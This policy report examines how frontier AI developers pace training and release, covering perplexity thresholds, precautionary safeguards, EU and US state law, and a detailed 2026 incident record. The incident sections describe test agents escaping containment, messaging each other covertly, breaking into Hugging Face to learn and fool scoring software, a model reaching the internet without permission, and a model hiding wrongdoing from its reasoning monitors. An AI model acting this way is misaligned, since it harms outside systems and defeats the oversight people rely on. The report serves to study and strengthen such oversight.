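In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues that companies should use loss, or perplexity, to compare their models and set shared limits. He thinks most surprising new abilities come from better pretraining, so a measure of pretraining should stay useful after particular tests become too easy. As evidence, he cites a sequence of OpenAI's models. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning. He says models became transformative in mathematics and cybersecurity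 below 0.8, and that one at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematical results.

This is good evidence that loss tracks something important, but much weaker evidence that anyone can use it to foresee a particular danger. Pachocki says nobody could tell in advance that those abilities would appear at those loss levels, and that he doesn't know what will appear at 0.68 to 0.70. A company could still treat that range as a sign that unexpected abilities may appear, which would justify stronger security and wider testing, but it couldn't decide from the loss alone whether to build filters for biology or for hacking.

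Jared Kaplan of Anthropic calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan objects to using it as the basis for a limit. His main complaint is that it misses reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with ability measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

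| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that required stronger safeguards below a loss of 0.88 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to o3, which was more capable. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly identical losses, although their scores rose from 130 to 140. Pachocki himself acknowledges this weakness.

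Kaplan also thinks developers could easily game the measure. Another Chinese outlet, 凤凰网科技, reports his argument in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026): a company could, at almost no cost, adjust its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity on any text with a Z is infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would spot that trick at once but might miss a subtler one. It also isn't always clear what counts as cheating, because a company might have honest reasons to train a model for something other than predicting the next token.

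Comparing companies' losses is difficult even when nobody cheats, because the average loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage and each has a total loss of 90. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has an average loss of 0.9, while one that splits it into 80 has an average of 1.125. Microsoft avoided this problem by measuring its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same method of splitting text, and got 0.819. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies may need to divide by the length of the text instead. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily create a shared set of test data.

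The floor is harder to deal with, because nobody knows its value. If it is 0.6, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the loss above the floor. If it is 0.4, the same fall removes less than a quarter. A fixed margin could therefore cover a modest improvement or a large one.

Kaplan's first objection applies to planning as well as to limits, but a developer can partly correct for it. In his figures, reinforcement learning and related work took OpenAI from GPT-4o to o3, adding 22 points at almost the same loss. Before a new run, a company could forecast the loss, estimate the base model's score from it, and add a gain at least as large as later training has produced in the past. Gaming is a smaller problem when a company uses the number for its own planning, because it would mostly be misleading itself. It becomes serious when an unfavorable forecast would force the company to wait.

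### Acting without proof: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without proof that the model needed them, because its policy at the time required them in cases of doubt.

A rule of this kind makes forecasting easier, because the developer has to predict only whether it will be able to prove that a future model won't help a beginner make a weapon. Predicting whether the model will actually help is very hard, as Anthropic's long and inconclusive trials showed. If the current model gets most of the questions on a safety test right, the next will probably get nearly all of them right, and the test can then no longer be used to show that the model is harmless. The developer can foresee this before training and prepare for it.

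Anthropic had prepared, and already had many of the security controls seven months earlier. This made it practical to be cautious, because by May it mainly had to finish the work and accept some complaints about filters. If it had started only when the doubts arose, it would have had to choose between a long delay and a release without the protections.

But Anthropic made that decision at release, and Opus 4 had been just as vulnerable to theft during training and testing. Before training, the company should have asked whether it would later be able to rule out the danger, and strengthened security if the answer was probably no.

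### How many false alarms are worth one miss?

A developer that takes precautions when it is unsure whether a model is dangerous will sometimes take them for a harmless one. Whether that is acceptable depends on the precaution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that failing to protect a dangerous model causes a loss of 50 units. If the model turns out to be harmless, applying stronger filters and security that are already built causes a loss of 1 unit, and delaying a training run causes a loss of 10. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the developer should take a precaution when *p* × 50 is greater than (1 − *p*) × the loss from taking it unnecessarily.

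That means using the filters and security above a probability of about 2%, and delaying above about 17%. An uncertain forecast of, say, 10% can therefore justify protections that a company has already built without justifying a delay. This reasoning supports Anthropic's decision about Opus 4, even if the model was harmless all along, but it doesn't show that Anthropic should have paused a training run on equally weak evidence.

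Preparing early also makes false alarms less disruptive. A company with secure buildings ready can move a training run into them instead of having to stop it. Preparations made for a false alarm can still be useful later, because the next model may need the same protections.

The calculation leaves out the fact that people stop believing repeated alarms. It would help if companies said in advance how often they expect an alarm to be false. With a trigger at 2%, a company should expect most of its alarms to concern harmless models, so one false alarm doesn't show that the policy has failed.

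The company also bears only part of the loss from a miss. If the public bears 45 of the 50 units of loss, a company that considers only its own losses will delay training only if it is at least 67% sure that the model is dangerous, instead of 17%. This could happen even if its forecast is honest and accurate.

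## What happened in 2026 when models became dangerous during training?

In 2026, several OpenAI models became able to break into well-defended computer systems before the company released them. OpenAI therefore had to decide, in real cases, when its framework required safeguards. The first case involved a dispute over one phrase in the framework.

### The February dispute over internal use

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI rated High for cyber ability. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, warned in February that the company might have skipped them. OpenAI replied that they were due only when High cyber ability came together with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this, according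 to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*

The wording allows either reading. One sensible reason for OpenAI's is that a model needing new instructions every few minutes has little chance to do much harm unnoticed. But under that reading, the safeguards also depend on how long a model can work alone, which is a second judgement that OpenAI makes itself. Five months later, OpenAI was testing models that worked alone for days.

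### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. To find out the most the models could do, OpenAI turned off protections that customers' versions have. It ran the models in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents, which were copies of the models each working on its own problem, found ways out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

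Most of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, played a smaller part. An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that 1,200 agents had sent each other 70,000 messages and that 700 of them had joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The agents could already produce the answers without properly solving the problems. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's scoring software didn't run the check that the agents were trying to pass, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

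OpenAI learned of its part in the break-in about a week later. It had seen earlier signs of trouble. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes one of them, an alert in June.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for each other and reached the internet without permission | One team noticed, but the managers who handled the July outage didn't know how serious it was |
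| 27 June | Used their messages to help them move through the network | On-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Closed some of the gaps, rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Started exchanging messages again and regained internet access | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
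| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Investigated an alert, traced the break-in to its own models and disclosed it |

OpenAI therefore had at least three chances to intervene before the break-in. Requiring safeguards earlier wouldn't have been enough if staff still decided to let the test continue. Staff also needed clear instructions about when to stop a test and who could order the stop. OpenAI has since started writing clearer rules on both.

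Monitoring would have helped too. OpenAI was monitoring many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. Constantin reported that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the research model could do. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company has improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident.

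The incident strongly supports METR's argument that a model can endanger the public before its release. METR had no such case to cite in January 2025. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the research model, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it. Customers' versions were also much safer. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it.

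A rule that applied before internal deployment might not have covered it either. OpenAI was testing the models rather than using them for its own work, and it isn't clear whether a test with more than a thousand agents counts as "large-scale internal deployment". The company was also running the test partly to find out which safeguards the models needed. It had a good reason to switch off refusals, since testers can't measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to try. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, which can run without changing what the test measures.

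Some of the dangerous behaviour had developed during reinforcement learning. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common as the run went on, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. A check before the run could not have found a tendency that didn't exist yet, but monitoring during the run could have shown the increase while there was still time to stop.

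### Had OpenAI already crossed its Critical threshold?

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, several critics argued that the models had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which the company had promised to halt development. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" the internal model met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported this. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating.

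A model can reach the Critical level for cyber in two ways. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help. The agents found and exploited unknown flaws, and no person told them to attack Hugging Face. But Johnson acknowledged that these flaws might not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of the core of an operating system. It is also debatable whether the agents broke into "many" such systems.

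The other is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal. This fits the incident better, because the agents chose the target and planned the attack themselves. OpenAI could still object that Hugging Face wasn't a hardened target, or that hundreds of agents had pooled their work. Some agents also had far more computing power for reasoning than customers can buy. The threshold describes what "the model" can do without saying how many copies may work together, though anyone worried about the damage would hardly care whether one agent or 700 caused it.

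OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. It evidently didn't rate the research model Critical, because it later called Astra the first model it had given that designation. But in an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted researchers' access to it. For that one model, this was about as strict as a halt. A Critical rating would also have raised the question of whether OpenAI could keep developing similar models before it had written a safeguard standard for them.

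### Anthropic's models had broken out too

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Three companies were affected, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine.

Anthropic's policy no longer covered cyberattacks, so the company had no specific reason under it to delay a model because of hacking ability. The timing of the announcement suggests that Anthropic found the evidence by reviewing old tests. If so, its monitoring probably missed the break-ins when they happened.

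OpenAI had a detailed cyber threshold and Anthropic had none, yet models escaped during tests at both companies. This suggests the wording of the thresholds was only part of the problem. Both companies also trusted their test environments to contain models whose hacking ability they were testing.

### Astra and the two-week pause

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and discussions with experts. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use in which the model could take actions. It also strengthened protection of the model's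 weights, including with encryption. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required it to slow down.

On 18 August, OpenAI said it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it made its research systems more secure and extended monitoring. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development for safety reasons. In an interview quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

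The new monitoring system examines the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents spent days preparing and carrying out their attack, but it may be too slow for a model that needs only a few minutes.

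Monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to produce their output. If a company used a fixed number of chips only to produce output, work that used to take 10 days would take 12, and the company would lose about two months of work a year, compared with two weeks for the pause. The actual loss is smaller because training also uses computing power to update the weights, and the 20% doesn't apply to that part. Even so, permanent monitoring could slow a company down more than an occasional pause.

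### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

OpenAI had promised to halt development of any model that it found, or forecast, to be Critical. In August, it halted less than it had promised, continuing some Astra training and testing that met the new requirements while a significant amount of other work remained paused.

This didn't clearly break the rule, because being unable to rule out an ability is weaker than finding or forecasting it. OpenAI declared Astra Critical on 1 September and described the safeguards the model needed in the same post, so Astra was never officially Critical without a published description of them. OpenAI decides both when a model is Critical and which safeguards are adequate, so it can always announce the two together.

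There was also a good argument against stopping everything, because OpenAI needed to run Astra to test its new safeguards. It moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first. A partial pause makes sense if the remaining work is contained and helps make the model safer, but outsiders couldn't check either condition in August.

OpenAI says it restarted the large RL run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. The company made that decision itself. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November the company agreed to let METR assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on its largest RL run.

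### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI based the rating on automated tests and expert-led assessments. According to OpenAI, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test while generating far less output. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

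In the expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer running it. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. This is close to the kind of evidence Johnson thought might be missing for the July models.

The rating is still OpenAI's own judgement. The threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, while OpenAI's announcement describes one browser and one operating system. The benchmark results also come from a version with the access OpenAI planned for security defenders, so they show what the model can do rather than what most customers could get from it. The comparison with Sol doesn't settle the argument about the research model that led the July attack, because that model was more capable than Sol.

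### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI released the model widely as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing that it might be Critical. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

Other customers got a more restricted version. In tests with prompts designed to get round its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because about one in 12 still got past the refusals, OpenAI also uses filters and tracks suspicious accounts. It refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned actions whenever customers let it use tools, and can stop a task automatically.

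OpenAI acknowledged that these restrictions would also block some legitimate work by businesses and government agencies trying to protect their systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The company warned that the monitoring might also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour from July by giving it the hardest ExploitGym problems and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to attack them in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, but Astra never tried. This is encouraging, though OpenAI later cautioned that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal wrongdoing in its written reasoning, which made monitoring less dependable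 just as the company was starting to rely on it more.

### The 11-day halt in September

OpenAI's new training controls failed within a month of the large run restarting. On 20 September, an internal model in training was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog post. It found a gap in the network controls and consulted an outside chatbot without permission. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and that a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours because it didn't stop automatically, although staff had expected it to.

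OpenAI had become much better at detecting problems since July, when it took about a week to discover the break-in, but its ability to stop a model hadn't improved as much. If the 30-minute limit from August applied to this alert, OpenAI exceeded it by about two hours.

The company then suspended RL training and internal use of its frontier models until 1 October, its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environment. The agents escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the problems before resuming. In the tests, the agents didn't find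 an easy way to reach the internet while hiding from OpenAI's monitors.

Researchers gave the agents code and hints, but the results still show that OpenAI's research systems had several ways out after the repairs it made in August. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not yet have finished their safety and alignment training, so containment matters most during training. A company also has to check its containment again for every more capable model, because the new model may find a way out that its predecessor missed.

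OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, and it still released Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November. Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training partly because it expected a company that paused alone to fall behind. It now seems that a leading company can pause briefly without falling behind. The two pauses provide little evidence about the effects of a pause of several years, which a company might need if it had to wait for protection against the most capable states.

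### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI published guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would be as thorough as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

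*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the reviews should work. After the training team has made its case, another employee writes a report that looks for weaknesses in it, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice-president, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a high-priority alert in time. Under the guidelines, OpenAI should also have a plan to pause every affected run immediately if it discovers a new problem that undermines a safety case.

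The guidelines include measures to keep evidence reliable. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends storing records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter. OpenAI also advises against letting automated graders see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded or penalized for its reasoning may learn to hide its plans.

An individual veto is a stronger check than OpenAI's usual process, in which the company's leadership can overrule an internal group's recommendations. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and some are also responsible for making its research succeed. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, and the guidelines don't cover pretraining.

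In November, OpenAI started to enforce part of this through software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that checks whether each research job may keep getting output from a model. Researchers must link any job that runs AI agents to an approved safety case. Once someone decides to stop a job, Control Room cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, no research job gets any output.

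This would have addressed the failed stop in September, but it wouldn't have helped in June, when staff saw the alert and decided the test could continue. Linking jobs to safety cases also makes it harder for a researcher to skip the review, though the check depends on the quality of the safety case OpenAI approved.

### Reviews between research, internal use and release

On 18 November, OpenAI described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that the move to internal use is important because the model becomes much less isolated. During training, it has no access to the live internet. When employees start using it, they may give it access to the internet, their Slack conversations, and the company's code and internal systems. OpenAI then has to rely more on the model's alignment and on monitoring.

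The review is especially valuable for a model that helps with AI research, because such a model could affect the company's next models long before its own release. But the review comes too late for problems that arise during RL, so the company needs both the review and the safety case for training.

OpenAI also agreed to give four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to internal models and systems. This is a better check than relying on OpenAI's own summary, although ITPro doesn't mention that they can block a training run. California's attorney general had just sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

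### Did the rules or the incidents prompt the safeguards?

OpenAI had its release safeguards ready on time, but many of its safeguards for training came only after something had gone wrong.

| Safeguard | When OpenAI put it in place | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of hacking tests | After the July break-in | The incident |
| Stronger isolation for training and tests | After July, and again after September | The incidents |
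| Encryption and universal monitoring for Astra | After tests suggested that Astra might be Critical | The written rule |
| Alignment test before internal use | After Astra existed, but before its wide internal use as a coding agent | Both |
| Stronger refusals, filters and limited access for Astra | Before release | The written rule |
| Safety cases for RL | After both escapes | Mostly the incidents |

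OpenAI said the changes it announced in August were part of a broader tightening as models became more capable, and not simply a reaction to Hugging Face. This is partly true, because its framework gave it a reason to slow down work on Astra, which had harmed nobody, and to delay the release until stronger safeguards were ready. Without the framework, OpenAI might have released Astra earlier under commercial pressure.

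The framework was much less useful during training. OpenAI discovered Astra's ability by testing an existing model, so some versions of the weights were probably dangerous before the company added the extra protection. OpenAI's promise to act on forecasts doesn't seem to have helped, since its account of the decision begins with test results. The two-week RL pause also came after the break-in, according to OpenAI's September account, and the company used it to fix the kinds of weaknesses the agents had exploited.

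In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI said it was now applying safeguards earlier in training and in more of its internal tests. The July incident probably made Astra's tests safer. Astra was better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, and by early August OpenAI had restricted the research environment where it was testing Astra. If the July agents had stayed inside their test environment, OpenAI might have monitored Astra as little during tests as it had monitored them.

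## What does the law require before training, internal use or release?

No EU, California or US federal law now in force forbids developers to start a training run before their safeguards are ready. OpenAI decided for itself when to pause training in 2026 and when to resume. EU rules come closest to such a ban, because companies that follow the EU's code of practice promise to continue development only while they judge the risks acceptable. Most other duties apply at release, or require a company to publish a safety policy and follow it.

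### EU rules before and during training

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will.

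Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies should estimate a model's total training compute before starting the large pretraining run, which they can do because they reserve chips well in advance. A company may therefore have to notify the Commission before training begins, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer. It can argue that its model shouldn't be classified as posing systemic risk, but it can't use planned safeguards as grounds.

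The company must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware. It can show that it complies by following the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must find another adequate way to show that it complies.

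The table applies these rules to the first model from a hypothetical company that signs the Code. Training the model takes 100 days and 5 × 10^25 operations.

| Date | Event | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | It settles the size of the run | Notify the Commission by 15 March |
| 1 April | Pretraining starts | Nothing that requires approval |
| 12 April | Four weeks have passed since it notified the Commission | Have its safety framework approved internally |
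| 21 April | Training passes 10^25 operations | Meet the Act's duties for systemic-risk models |
| 10 July | Training ends | Continue to assess and reduce risks |
| 1 September | EU release | Have completed a full risk assessment, and give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model |

The framework can be delivered 11 days after training starts, and the duties for systemic-risk models formally begin a fifth of the way through the training run. When those duties start is open to argument, because under the Commission's guidelines a model's life begins at the start of pretraining and risk should be managed throughout that life.

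The Code's strictest rule allows a signatory to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must act before going further. Read literally, this could stop a training run partway through, or prevent it from starting if the forecast is bad enough.

However, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, within limits set by the Code. The criteria must normally include measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model hasn't reached, and a safety margin for errors in testing. The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. But it needs to complete a full assessment only before release. During training, it can rely on lighter tests at points it chooses, so it might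 not discover in time that it should stop.

### What security does the Code expect?

A company has to secure a model throughout its life, until it deletes or publishes the weights. The Code (Samwald and colleagues) requires each company to name the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include dishonest insiders and outside groups with about ten experienced professionals, several months and up to €1 million. The draft SL5 standard assumes attackers with 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. A company can therefore meet the Code's minimum without being able to resist a major state, unless its models' abilities make an attack by one likely enough that it should plan for it.

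Some of the expected measures are useful even before a finished model exists to steal. They include keeping a register of every copy of the weights, checking the backgrounds of people who might get access, looking for signs of tampering in the training data, and isolating models so that they can't copy themselves to outside systems.

The Code lets companies phase these measures in as a model becomes more capable. That is reasonable for the first weeks of pretraining, when the weights are worth little, but it relies on the company noticing when they become valuable. The security commitment also doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public.

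### Models that never reach the market

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that trains a model for sale has to manage the model's risks during development, but these rules may not apply to a company that never intends to sell its model.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, using a model internally counts as putting it on the market if it is used in processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that runs a company's customer service would probably qualify. The research model behind the Hugging Face break-in probably wouldn't, since OpenAI was only testing it.

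A model that does AI research is harder to classify. Its work may go into a successor that the company sells, but that doesn't clearly make the model essential for providing a product. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk, and a company's report on a model must describe how it has used that model to develop others. This helps regulators understand a model that is for sale, but doesn't cover one that stays inside the company and falls outside the Act.

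Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking these rules. Under Article 93, it can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or to reduce a risk if an official evaluation has raised serious concern.

### California makes companies follow their own policies

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The law requires these companies to publish and follow a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it "extensively internally".

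SB 53 requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it sets no minimum safeguard. If one company promises to have SL4 security before training and another promises only to consider its security at regular intervals, only the first breaks the law by starting a run without SL4. This gives companies a reason to promise less. They can also change a promise that has become inconvenient, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

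The company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are confidential. The company doesn't need the state's permission to continue using a model internally, and it could use one for six weeks and release it before the next summary is due.

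California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Before training a model covered by the bill, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down fully.

### New York's version starts in January 2027

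New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows SB 53 but is stricter in a few details.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
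| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule set by the company | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
| Filing required before development | None | The company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts |

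New York's filing requirement technically applies before training, because a large developer may not develop a frontier model in the state without filing. But to file, the company only has to identify itself and pay a share of the regulator's costs, and it does not need to have any safeguards. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, with annual revenue of $500 million, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. A company could easily decide that delaying a model would cost more than the penalty.

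Both states also define incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company could have its best model stolen without having to report it under either law. The EU Code is much stricter and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights.

The break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so under California law it would most plausibly count as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. That category excludes behaviour in a test designed to produce it, and applies only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute both conditions, since OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not escape.

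### How OpenAI reads its legal duties

OpenAI has designated its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, as the framework that SB 53 requires. The document is also the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU Code. SB 53 requires a company to follow its designated framework, but OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is in a different document. Breaking that promise therefore wouldn't necessarily violate this requirement, though OpenAI might be liable if it had made misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

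OpenAI's document covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight. SB 53 requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use more broadly, and gives getting around oversight as one example. Using an internal model to help make a biological weapon, as an employee might, would seem to fall under the law but outside OpenAI's document.

OpenAI also keeps wide discretion over testing during development. Under the Code, signatories run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they have described and justified in advance. OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run such tests. Its example triggers are the release of an updated model and a reason to think a model's risks have changed, neither of which is a fixed checkpoint in training. The full version that OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office may be more specific, but the public can't hold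 the company to that.

OpenAI says it encrypts weights, may require several people to approve access, and runs models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections by default. It published this at about the time its agents first reached the internet without permission. A company can accurately describe its normal safeguards even when they have gaps, so regulators need some way to check them.

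### US federal action at release

No general federal law requires safeguards for frontier models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

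Thirty days of early access gives officials time to test a model and warn the developer, but it is late for addressing risks inside the company. If the government had received Mythos Preview 30 days before Anthropic announced it, Anthropic's staff would already have been using the model for 12 days, and the weights would have existed for longer than that.

The government has also acted after release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Export controls normally restrict what companies may send abroad or share with foreign nationals. They let the government stop sales quickly, but they weren't designed to check whether a developer had adequate safeguards before training. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI did so.

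Lawfare's analysis concludes that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice. A company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will think carefully before refusing a voluntary request. But companies can't easily prepare for requirements they don't know. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, officials were refusing to release information about the arrangement.

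Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, worries that secrecy makes it easier for testing to turn into compulsory licensing. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by Mowshowitz, quotes him as preferring that a civilian agency do the testing, mostly without classified procedures. He means the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for evaluating AI.

### What Congress could add

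OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation would make CAISI's evaluations mandatory for the most capable models. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The proposal also includes security requirements for model weights, independent audits and whistleblower protections. The weight security requirements are the most likely to matter during training, though their effect would depend on the security level Congress chose and the deadline for meeting it.

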